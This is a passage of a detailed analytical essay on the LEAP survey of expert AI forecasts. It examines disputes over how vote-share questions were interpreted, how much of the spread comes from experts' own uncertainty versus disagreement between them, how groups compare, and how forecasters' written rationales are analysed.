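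Murphy and colleagues first reported the 23% as a chance of rapid progress. They likewise reported the 28% as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", their summary of the slow scenario.

### The dispute over the 23%

Objections appeared within days on the EA Forum, an Effective Altruism discussion site. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that the published percentages were forecasts of vote shares. Bouchard noted that predicting Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving him a 55% chance of winning the election.

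Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will agree that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted. Nearly all of them would give the same answer. Bouchard concluded that someone who saw a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, and someone who saw a 49% chance should answer 0%. This is right if they report the most likely result, but under squared error their best answers are their probabilities, 51% and 49%. So the Institute's original interpretation could have been correct, but only if respondents expected a nearly unanimous panel and knew to report an average. They had little reason to expect near-unanimity, because whether AI progress has been "rapid" is much more open to argument than whether a volcano has erupted.

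Another forum writer, titotal (2025), took up the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, distinguishing three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey asked the third question, but a footnote in the survey's report described the second, and the main text presented the results as answers to the first.

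To show that even the first two can have different answers, titotal imagines a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid and, by mistake, with 20% probability if it isn't. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

If the report confused these questions, respondents probably did too. At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, acknowledged on the forum that he had misread the question.

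In a first reply, Murphy accepted a smaller correction, that the report should have called the figure the chance that a scenario is the best match, but still defended calling it a probability. Murphy argued that the panel's collective judgement can stand in for the truth, which lets the Institute reward good forecasts where no official answer exists. Ezra Karger, the report's corresponding author, gave titotal another reason, using the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes yields an answer that is more useful than his fixed opinion and that the Institute can score.

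Karger's argument is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. As titotal replied, someone might say 50% because they see an even chance of rapid progress and trust the panel to recognise it, or because they think the panel votes at random. The Institute eventually agreed and corrected the wording by early December 2025.

Even with the corrected description, the data are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. Even if all of them did, very different beliefs could produce the 23% figure. If they expected 80% of the panel to vote "rapid" if progress were rapid and 5% to do so otherwise, 23% implies that they gave rapid progress a probability of (23 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) = 24%. If they instead expected 20% to vote "rapid" even without rapid progress, the same answer implies only 5%.

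Karger also argued that the mistake has little effect on the report's five main findings because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that this was fair. In particular, the objection does not weaken the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. If some panelists would vote "rapid" whatever happened, the experts' true probability of rapid progress is probably lower than 23%, which would put them even further from the company leaders.

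### Was the slow scenario too fast?

Bouchard originally objected that the "slow" scenario already describes something close to AGI. Because there was no option below it, Bouchard argued, respondents could treat a large amount of progress as the minimum. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching all the abilities in that scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%, and thought the lowest option should have described stagnation or modest improvement.

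Murphy replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that the team had told respondents in the instructions that progress might be uneven across abilities. The team had also tested versions with a section on current capabilities, but longer surveys tend to produce more careless answers. Murphy added that some panelists, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

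Bouchard's best evidence concerned household robots. Metaculus forecasters expected a reliable, general household robot only in mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected a general-purpose humanoid around 2035. But the slow scenario requires less capable robots, which work in some homes, more slowly than most people, in a consistent environment and with occasional help. The software requirement also looks less demanding now than it did in 2025. In May 2026, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. It must succeed half the time on longer tasks, so doing half of all eight-hour freelance jobs no longer seems remote, although METR's tasks aren't the same as freelance work. A probability below 0.1% for the whole scenario is therefore hard to defend.

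The original report was wrong to call the scenario a plateau. Respondents had read about robots loading dishwashers, but anyone who saw "28% chance of a plateau" would have thought that the alternative to moderate progress was almost no progress.

It is harder to say whether the high minimum influenced the forecasts. Benjamin Tereick, another participant in the discussion, saw no sign of it in the results. He argued that if most experts had thought even the slow scenario too ambitious, they should have expected most votes to go to "slow", yet on average they expected only 28%. Bouchard replied, correctly, that the descriptions might have caused that result, and that only a second version of the question could show whether they had. The obvious test is to give half of the panel a fourth option that describes stagnation and see how many votes move away from "moderate".

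Titotal suggested a simpler improvement, which is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario and then add a second question, about the vote, that the Institute can score. The direct question would have no official answer, but the Institute already asks one like that about AI as a technology of the decade or century. The 2026 AGI question solves part of the problem differently, by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The 80% is therefore a probability, though only of what the panel's opinion will be.

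## How much the experts disagree

The forecasts of AI-assisted work hours showed that experts can be unsure of their own numbers as well as disagree with one another. Experts who are all unsure need better evidence, but if each is fairly sure of a different number, most of them must be wrong, and it would help to know which ones.

Statisticians often measure spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. To separate the two kinds of spread, imagine picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's beliefs. By the law of total variance, the variance of outcomes drawn in this way equals the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. In symbols, with X for the outcome and I for the expert:

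Var(X) = E[Var(X | I)] + Var(E[X | I])

E stands for an average, and the bar means "according to that expert". The average of the experts' own variances measures how uncertain each expert is on average, and the variance of their means measures how much the experts disagree.

Suppose one expert's forecast has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and another's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their means is 20%, so

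uncertainty = (5² + 10²) ÷ 2 = 62.5

disagreement = ((10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²) ÷ 2 = 100.

The total variance is 162.5, and disagreement makes up 62% of it. If both experts had a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of about 12.7 points, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement.

Because the formula squares distances, a single outlier can have a large effect. Suppose nine experts have a mean of 10%, a tenth has a mean of 60%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Disagreement is then 69% of the total variance, even though nine of the ten agree exactly.

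### From three numbers to a distribution

LEAP's respondents usually give three quantiles, which aren't enough to determine a mean or a variance, so Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers. They use the beta family of curves for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and the gamma family for quantities with only one limit, such as investment, which can't fall below zero. They fit each curve numerically so that its quantiles are as close as possible to the ones the respondent gave. Finally, they mix the curves into one pooled distribution, using the survey weights.

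The result depends partly on the choice of curve. If a respondent's quartiles are 40%, 50% and 60%, an even spread of probability between 30% and 70% matches all three and has a variance of 133. A bell curve matches them too, but its longer tails give it a variance of 220. If every expert's range were this wide and the variance between their means were 150, disagreement would be 53% of the total with the even spread and 41% with the bell curve. Respondents give no information about the shape of the lowest and highest quarters of their distributions, where the curves differ most, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there. A smooth curve also fits some people's views poorly, such as those of someone who expects either a breakthrough or almost nothing.

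The pooled distribution may not be a good forecast. Forecasters are well calibrated if outcomes fall below their 25% quantiles a quarter of the time, below their 50% quantiles half the time, and so on. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a poorly calibrated one.

A pool of forecasts can be much too wide when the forecasters know different things, because mixing their forecasts doesn't combine their knowledge. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent numbers, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One forecaster knows the first number and another knows the second. Each is unsure only about the other number, so each forecast has a variance of 1. The difference between their means adds 0.5 on average, which gives the pool an average variance of 1.5. But the average squared distance between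 the outcome and the centre of the pool is only 0.5.

### Roughly half and half

On average across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance comes from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The split varies with the question and the date.

The pooled distribution for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 has an interquartile range of 7.3% to 34.6%. The standard deviation grows from 5.7 points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Experts' own uncertainty accounts for 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030, and disagreement between experts accounts for the rest. These figures imply that the variance from uncertainty grows about twelvefold between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts, while the variance from disagreement grows about twentyfold.

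The opposite happens with drug discovery. LEAP's experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. Disagreement accounts for 59% of the variance for 2027 and 52% for 2040. For 2040, the median forecast was 25%, while a quarter of the experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. Each expert also gave 25% and 75% quantiles, and the medians of these were 10% and 43%, so a typical expert considers most of the values between the panel's low and high forecasts quite plausible.

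Among members of the public, uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance and disagreement for the other 63%. The driverless taxi forecasts for 2030 suggest an explanation other than the public being more divided than the experts.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Middle half of the group's 50% quantiles | 10% to 40% | 3% to 25% | 5% to 29% |
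| Medians of their 25% and 75% quantiles | 8% and 35% | 4% and 20% | 5% and 20% |
| Share of variance due to disagreement | 47% | 48% | 66% |

The public's forecasts are slightly closer together than the experts'. Disagreement still has a larger share among the public because a typical member gives a range only 15 points wide, compared with 27 for an expert. Perhaps members of the public think less about what could make them wrong. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare the groups' calibration as questions are settled, which should show whether the narrower ranges are justified.

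### Profession explains little

Murphy and colleagues checked whether economists are sceptical about AI and people at AI companies are optimistic, as one might expect. They used 68 forecasts for which it is clear which direction means faster progress, drawn from 14 questions, many with several dates and quantiles. The panel's four fields form six pairs, and comparing each pair on every forecast gives 408 comparisons.

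Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold used, about 20 would be significant by chance if the fields didn't differ, and Murphy and colleagues consider 32 similar to this. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But they overlap heavily, since people who give a high 25% quantile usually give a high 75% quantile too, so one accidental difference can produce several significant results. The 32 results are compatible with chance, but small differences between fields could also have produced them.

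The number of respondents limits what these tests can detect. The smallest field has only 68, and not everyone answered every wave. Murphy and colleagues measure differences between groups with Cliff's delta. They compare every member of one group with every member of the other, then take the share of pairs in which the first person expects faster progress and subtract the share in which the second does. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to expect faster progress, and a delta of 1 means everyone in the first group expects faster progress than everyone in the second.

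The delta between experts and the public across the 68 forecasts is 0.16, which means that, ignoring ties, the expert expects faster progress in 58% of pairs of one expert and one member of the public. By a rough calculation, a test with 70 people in each group would detect a difference of this size less than four times in ten. The results therefore make a large gap between economists and industry staff unlikely, but the tests could easily have missed a modest one.

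### How superforecasters and the public differ from experts

The public expects less progress than experts do on 71% of the 68 forecasts and more on 21%, with no significant difference on the rest. On FrontierMath, for example, the median member of the public predicted a best AI score of 50% by 2030, while the median expert predicted 75%.

Murphy and colleagues tested whether careless answers could explain the gap by comparing the forecasts of 832 members of the public with their accuracy on 24 earlier forecasting questions. The more accurate half expected less progress than the other half on 28% of forecasts and more on 22%. This is evidence against the idea that inattentive respondents are pulling the public's forecasts down.

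Superforecasters also tend to expect less progress than experts, but the difference is smaller (a delta of 0.098). They expect significantly less on 26% of forecasts and significantly more on 4%, with no significant difference on the other 69%. The contrast with the public is partly due to the smaller sample of superforecasters. A delta of about 0.07 is roughly enough for significance with 1,400 members of the public, but with 60 superforecasters the delta must be about 0.16.

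How the groups rank also depends on the question and the date. Superforecasters expect fewer driverless taxis than experts do, but their median for AI-discovered drugs in 2040 is higher (45% and 25%). The public's median on the drug question is higher than the experts' for 2027 (2.5% and 1.6%) but lower for 2040 (15% and 25%). The public also expects a slightly larger vote for the rapid scenario than experts do (26% and 23%), even though it forecasts slower progress on most other questions.

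More recent survey waves weaken the idea that superforecasters are the cautious group. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they were the most optimistic group about automated forecasting. Their median forecast was that AI would surpass the superforecaster benchmark by 2028 on ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with human ones. Good Judgment quotes this summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* but objects that the full report gives a very different picture. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business depends on human forecasters.

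Superforecasters also gave the earlier date for the eight-hour software tasks. Between 2025 and 2026, their ratings of AI's effect on society moved closer to the experts'.

### Capabilities or economic effects

Two people can disagree about the future economy because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. A forecast of economic growth doesn't show which. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate the two. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took about eight hours on average, far longer than a LEAP wave, and the experts received $100 an hour.

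Respondents forecast US economic growth, labour force participation and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios very similar to LEAP's, which don't specify how widely people use AI. They then forecast the same outcomes again, assuming each scenario in turn. If two economists both assume the rapid scenario and still forecast different growth rates, the difference can't come from how likely they think that scenario is.

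On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The public gave rapid progress 18.1%. These are probabilities that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, so they don't have the problem that affected LEAP's vote shares. The two figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's vote shares of 23% for experts and 26% for the public. Different people answered the two surveys, but the results support the suspicion that 23% overstates how likely experts think rapid progress is.

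The median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product for 2045 to 2049 were:

| Group | Overall forecast | Supposing rapid AI progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close together, and none is far above recent growth of 2.4%. The economists said their forecasts were modest mainly because new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, and they often cited electrification, cars and personal computers.

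The economists agree much less about what rapid AI progress would do. Their pooled distribution for that scenario in 2050 gives a 10% chance that growth exceeds 8.4%. Labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, is currently about 62%. The pooled 10% and 90% quantiles for participation in the same scenario and year are 44.8% and 64.7%. The upper figure is slightly above today's rate, while the lower one would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labour force.

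Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about which capabilities will arrive. Published work gives this some support. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth keeps accelerating because AI automates research as well as production. Karger and colleagues point out that these positions are partly compatible because they assume very different AI systems.

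Among the survey's experts, however, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than different beliefs about the pace of AI progress. They reached this result by splitting the variance between the two sources. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups, much as in LEAP.

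An invented comparison based on the survey's figures shows why this is plausible. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario 7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Take one economist at each of these points, and suppose both expect growth of 3.5% if progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. Their overall forecasts are

0.07 × 3.5% + 0.93 × 2.5% = 2.57%

0.20 × 3.5% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 2.70%.

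They differ by only 0.13 points. If two economists both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but one thinks growth would still be 2.5% and the other thinks it would be 7%, their overall forecasts are 2.5% and 3.13%, a difference of 0.63 points. The median economist gave growth a 10% chance of exceeding that 7%. Even the 0.63-point difference is small compared with the 4.5-point gap between their forecasts for the rapid scenario, because both think that scenario is unlikely. Economists with similar overall forecasts can therefore disagree widely about what powerful AI would do.

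Karger and colleagues' result depends on how precisely the scenarios specify what AI can do. Respondents had to choose the best match, so "rapid" covers both a world slightly beyond the moderate scenario and one far beyond the rapid description. The scenarios also describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. One economist might forecast 3% growth and another 8% because they expect different AI systems in the 2040s, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about AI's economic effects. The researchers could separate disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about economic effects by asking for growth in 2050 under scenarios that describe AI in 2045.

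### Two camps or a continuum

Some LEAP rationales express sharply opposed views, but they don't show that the experts are split into two camps. One expert wrote, "I believe that there is wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI." Another wrote, "Rapid progress scenario is unhinged." Any group with a wide spread of views includes people who disagree this much, even if most members are somewhere in between. The 51% figure is also inconclusive, because two camps, an even spread or a few outliers could each produce it.

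If experts formed two camps on a question, their forecasts would have two peaks with few in between. Murphy and colleagues report enough of the distribution for the Millennium Prize question to check this roughly. For 2040, they give the median, the interquartile range, and the cutoffs for the lowest tenth of forecasts (15% or less) and the highest tenth (95% or more). Dividing the share of experts in each interval these figures mark off by the interval's width gives the density of forecasts there.

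| Probability for 2040 | Share of experts | Share per ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 15% to 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 30% to 60% | 25% | 8% |
| 60% to 81% | 25% | 12% |
| 81% to 95% | 15% | 11% |

The interval from 30% to 60% is slightly less crowded than the others but still contains many answers. On this question, the experts' answers look more like a continuum than two camps. Five points are too few to reveal a narrow gap, so a full plot of the answers would be a better test.

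It would also help to know whether the same people give the low or high forecasts on different questions. If those who expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem also expect many driverless taxis and AI-discovered drugs, their forecasts probably share a common cause, such as a general belief about the pace of progress. This alone wouldn't show two camps, since people could be spread evenly from very cautious to very bold. The case for two camps would be strong if respondents kept similar positions across questions and those positions clustered around two points.

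The group results give some reason to doubt that forecasters can be placed on a single scale from slower to faster progress. Superforecasters give lower forecasts than experts for driverless taxis but higher ones for drugs. In the economists' survey, beliefs about AI's capabilities explained less of the disagreement over growth than beliefs about its effects did. Someone could expect relatively fast progress in mathematics and relatively slow change in the economy.

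Murphy and colleagues plan to look for "schools of thought", groups of respondents who give similar answers across many questions, but no such analysis of LEAP seems to have appeared yet. The analysis will need care because many clustering methods divide even a smooth continuum into as many groups as the analyst requests. A more convincing test would be to form the groups using answers to some questions, then check whether group membership predicts answers to the others better than respondents' positions on a single scale do.

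Some experts may not belong to either side. One described being torn between thinking that AI is overhyped and developers will run out of good training data, and thinking that people are deluded about how special human intelligence is. Grouping experts only by their median forecasts might put this person with someone who firmly expects moderate progress. The widths of their forecast ranges could help distinguish them.

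## How written reasons are sorted into low and high forecasts

LEAP's organisers know about that expert's mixed feelings only because each forecasting question comes with a plain-text box where respondents explain their answers. In the first three waves, experts wrote more than 460,000 words in these boxes. Their rationales average 92 words, so there are about 5,000 of them. 8% are longer than 200 words, compared with 23% of superforecasters' rationales.

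Most rationales are closer to notes than to full arguments. The median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions, or about seven to nine minutes per question. In that time, the expert had to read the background, choose as many as nine numbers and write the explanation.

Murphy and colleagues removed respondents who averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and fewer than ten words per rationale. Two experts and 35 members of the public met both conditions. Speed alone wasn't enough for removal, because some panelists finish early by skipping questions on which they have inside information. Skipping these questions means that some of the best-informed people give no reasons on the subjects they know best.

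In each wave, human judges and language models score the rationales to decide which ones win prizes. The Institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that respondents can't write to please the judges, but this also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the judges reward evidence, clarity or length.

### From 25,000 words to two lists

For each question, Murphy and colleagues compare the reasons given by low forecasters with those given by high forecasters. LEAP's second wave had 277 expert respondents, who at the average rationale length would have written about 25,000 words on the Millennium Prize question. Murphy and colleagues condense these rationales under seven headings, including benchmark results, base rates and the meaning of "substantially assist". They describe how the two groups differ under each heading, then quote three high-forecast rationales and five low-forecast ones.

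Respondents with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's remark that Google DeepMind was close to a solution, while those with low forecasts mostly left it out or dismissed it. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people looking at different evidence, which a table of medians can't show.

The November 2025 account of the method gives no cut-off between "low" and "high" forecasts. If "low" means the bottom quarter, it covers experts who gave 30% or less for 2040. If it means everyone below the panel's median of 60%, it also covers someone who gave 55% and so thinks AI will probably succeed. One of the quoted low-forecast experts put the chance that anyone can solve any of the problems at no more than 60%, so that person's forecast for 2040 could have been close to the median.

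The question also covers three dates but has only one text box for reasons. Mayland's 2% for 2027 would fall in the bottom quarter of the experts' forecasts, while his 80% for 2040 is just below the top quarter, so his reasons could go on either list. Murphy and colleagues credit low-forecast respondents with noticing the Clay Institute's two-year wait, but Mayland noticed it too, and it has little bearing on 2040. A reader who sees this reason on the low-forecast list could easily mistake it for doubt about AI's mathematical ability.

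Words such as "many", "several" and "a significant minority" replace exact counts. A quarter of 277 experts is about 69 people, so "many" of them might be 20 or 60. Even exact counts could mislead, because someone with eight minutes to spare may write down one reason and leave out three others. If few high-forecast respondents mention base rates, the rest haven't necessarily rejected them.

It would also help to know whether two people sorting the same rationales would reach the same result. Mayland, who has his own forecasts on these questions, was one of those who analysed them. That is no evidence of bias, but a second reader working independently would provide a check. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for matches that happen by chance. Suppose two readers each mark 80% of rationales as doubting current AI methods, and they agree on 80% of the rationales. If they had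 marked at random at that rate, they would have agreed on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

(80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.375.

That is much less impressive than 80% sounds. Murphy and colleagues report no such check.

The team also sorted experts' written answers to create one of its questions. In the first wave, it asked experts to name AI's main cognitive limitations in 2025 and to predict which ones experts would name by 2030. Murphy explained in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post that the team turned the most common answers into a list for the next wave. The options included shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and hallucination (plausible but false statements).

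This let the panel, rather than the organisers, choose the weaknesses. But the list couldn't include a weakness that few experts thought of in the summer of 2025. The team also had to decide how to group the answers. For example, "Shallow reasoning" combines poor causal reasoning, poor logic and weakness outside mathematics and coding, and an expert might expect AI to overcome one of these long before the others.

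### When a high forecast means slower progress

A reason counts as "low-forecast" or "high-forecast" based only on the number given with it. A higher number can mean slower progress, as it does when the forecast is a date.

| Question | What a high forecast usually means | How Murphy and colleagues treat it when they compare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | Faster progress | Use the forecast as it is |
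| Share of the panel that will call each weakness a serious limitation in 2030 | Slower progress | Average the answers and subtract from 100% |
| Share of the panel that will name each barrier to adoption | Slower progress | Average the answers and subtract from 100% |
| Change in the number of white-collar jobs | Often slower progress, but not always | Leave it out |

On white-collar jobs, experts with high forecasts tend to argue that work has adapted to new technology before and will again. Those with low forecasts tend to argue that language models are well suited to office work and that layoffs have already begun. An expert who is bullish about AI may well give a high forecast on FrontierMath and a low one on jobs. Treating all the low-forecast reasons across LEAP's questions as the sceptics' case would therefore mix arguments from opposing sides.

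Murphy and colleagues exclude employment from their group comparisons because they can't tell whether a higher or lower forecast means faster AI progress. That seems right, since someone could expect powerful AI to create more office jobs than it destroys, and someone else could forecast job losses because they expect a recession. The survey asked how many jobs there would be, without asking how many AI would add or remove.

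The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected white-collar jobs to grow by 5% or more by 2030, but extending the recent trend gives 6.8%. An expert who answered 5% or 6% is therefore among the highest forecasters but still expects slower growth than in the past, which makes the labels even harder to interpret.

Subtracting from 100% puts the limitation question in the same direction as the others, but the averaging discards information. Suppose one respondent forecasts shares of 70%, 40% and 10% for three of the weaknesses, and another forecasts 40% for each. Both average 40%, so both score 60% after the subtraction. But the first expects AI to overcome one weakness and keep another, while the second expects the panel to split the same way on all three. Readers can see this difference only in the separate forecasts and the reasons for them.

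### How one forecaster got from a base rate to a number

The Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Mayland shows how much work can go into a short rationale. He began the driverless taxi question by examining its terms. The question counts only vehicles rated Level 4 or above on a scale from the engineering body SAE, which means they need no human help while driving themselves, though they may do so only in certain areas. Mayland checked how stable this definition had been, because a change to it could alter the answer even if the cars stayed the same.

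He then noted that the starting figure of 0.27% covered only Waymo, which publishes its trip numbers fairly openly, while the final count would also include Tesla, Uber and others, which might not publish theirs as openly. New technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then level off, and he thought driverless taxis were near the start of the fast stage. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that trips were doubling each year.

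Before settling on a number, he did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. He thought it could be too low if regulators were permissive and Elon Musk managed to turn large numbers of existing Teslas into driverless taxis, or too high if an accident led to a backlash. He ended up keeping the forecasts he had based on the trend, 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

Because the method is explicit, a reader can change one part of it. If an accident stopped growth for a single year, the 2030 figure would be

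0.27% × 2⁵ ≈ 8.6%.

This is close to the median superforecaster's 8%. Two people who disagree only about one bad year could give forecasts that look far apart.

The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, the result of tripling 0.27% every year. Mayland guessed that he was giving more weight than the experts to regulation and other physical obstacles. That may explain the gap in 2027, but his forecast for 2030 was close to their median of 20%. Rising from 7.3% to 20% in three years takes growth of only about 40% a year. The two medians may come from different people, so no single expert necessarily forecast that path. Still, the comparison suggests that Mayland and the typical expert disagreed more about when the obstacles would slow growth than about the level it would reach by 2030.

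His Millennium Prize forecast is harder to reconstruct. He weighed the problems' long history against Hassabis's claim, and considered that tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for machines. No formula connects these judgements to his 40% forecast for 2030.

### What a stated reason can and can't establish

A rationale is good evidence of how someone read the question. On the Millennium Prize question, high-forecast respondents tended to count any meaningful speed-up of human work as substantial assistance, while low-forecast respondents tended to count AI's help only if the work was unlikely without it. A shared definition might have narrowed the gap between their forecasts without anyone changing their mind about AI.

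A rationale can also show what evidence a respondent had noticed. Mayland was surprised that the panel's forecasts weren't higher, given DeepMind's claim, and pointed out that some forecasters might never have seen it. But a respondent who doesn't mention the claim may have seen it and thought it worthless. The organisers could ask respondents whether they had seen it.

Some of the evidence experts cite comes from the survey itself. Experts who forecast that many scientific papers would mention AI methods often pointed out that the share had roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022. One cited "the baseline data", the figures that everyone answering the question had on screen. Such a reason is popular partly because of what the organisers chose to show. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that shared background makes the forecasts less independent.

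It is much harder to show that a reason led to the forecast. Someone may feel sceptical, enter 10%, and then look for an argument to justify it, such as a base rate. The base rate could be true and relevant, but the forecast would have been the same without it. An experiment could test this by showing Hassabis's claim to a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' forecasts. The LEAP team has already tested how default values and the order of options affect answers, so it could probably test evidence in a similar way.

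Another reason for caution is that neither written rationales nor forecasters' reports of their own methods are a direct record of their thinking. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) studied whether people in forecasting tournaments used comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that suggest how often something happens. In one year of a tournament, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class, and software estimated from each rationale whether it contained one. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.29, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The software's estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.33 against 0.15 for the ticked boxes, so what people wrote was more informative than what they reported about their own method.

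### Do accurate forecasters write differently?

The tournaments asked questions such as whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile within about three months in 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which gives a rough idea of how often such launches happen. Karvetski and colleagues expected people who reasoned from how often similar events had happened in the past to be generally more accurate.

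One program was trained on 200 rationales, half of which used a comparison class. Words such as "year", "last" and "average" were useful clues that a rationale used one. Another program measured dialectical complexity, which is high when a writer weighs conflicting considerations ("however") rather than only adding support for one side ("moreover").

The first test used 27,507 rationales from 485 people hired through an online work platform. Forecasters who used more comparison classes were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.18), as were those whose rationales had higher dialectical complexity (0.20). Longer rationales also correlated with accuracy, but less strongly (0.12). The second test used four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, whose best performers became the first superforecasters. In that data, the correlations were 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical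 complexity.

These relationships are real but modest. Squaring 0.32 gives about 0.10, so differences in the use of comparison classes account for roughly a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues also tried to tell superforecasters' rationales from those of other trained teams by their language. Given one rationale from each group, their model would score the superforecaster's higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tested the model on the rationales they had used to fit it, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

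Rewarding good reasoning does not necessarily produce good forecasts. Some forecasters in the Good Judgment Project knew that judges would grade them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. Knowing this added about 21 words to a rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Working in a team added about 9 words and improved accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations. LEAP's separate prizes for accuracy therefore seem important, since a prize for rationales alone might mostly lead forecasters to write longer ones.

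Zong and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), had already found that people whose justifications contained more uncertain statements tended to forecast more accurately. They could also identify skilled forecasters from text alone. When Karvetski and colleagues looked for the same patterns, tentative words such as "perhaps" were associated with accuracy among the online workers but not in the Good Judgment Project. Quoting sources and writing in the first person were associated with accuracy only in the Good Judgment Project, while writing about the past was associated with accuracy in both groups.

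The tournaments don't justify trusting LEAP's low-forecast respondents over the high-forecast ones because they more often cited base rates on the Millennium Prize question. The tournament questions typically lasted from a few weeks to about a year, and in the 2019 tournament only 15 of the 399 were about technology. Past frequencies are most useful when the process that produced them stays much the same, and the experts disagree about whether AI will change how people do mathematics. Respondents can also choose different comparison classes, such as a century of failed attempts on famous problems or the recent history of AI overtaking mathematical benchmarks. A program that looks for words like "average" can detect that a writer made a comparison, but not whether it was the right one.

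LEAP's own data will eventually allow a better test. Once enough questions have resolved, the Institute could check whether the same features of a rationale predict accuracy about AI. It would need to test short and long horizons separately, because a habit that helps forecasters predict next year's benchmark scores might not help them predict outcomes in 2040.

### What readers lose in a summary

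There is a good case for publishing forecasters' models as well as their numbers and most common reasons. Someone who thinks driverless taxis will grow by 50% a year can put that rate into Mayland's calculation and get about 3% for 2030. Readers can't recalculate a forecast from the statement that many low-forecast experts worry about regulation. A published model also makes it easier to see whether two people disagree about the starting point, the growth rate or something the model leaves out.

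A respondent with eight minutes can't build a careful model of every question, and a formula can make a guess look more rigorous than it is. Mayland's arithmetic, for example, is simple, but nearly all the uncertainty is about whether doubling will continue. A sensible compromise would be to pay a few low, middle and high forecasters to work through one question at length. The Institute is already exploring ways to show selected rationales beside high and low forecasts while protecting respondents' privacy.

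Most readers see only a short summary, which can mislead them, as a dispute over LEAP's fifth wave shows. In a February 2026 blog post, the Institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group on automated forecasting progress" because their median date for AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment objected that many people who gave early dates had also explained why beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much.

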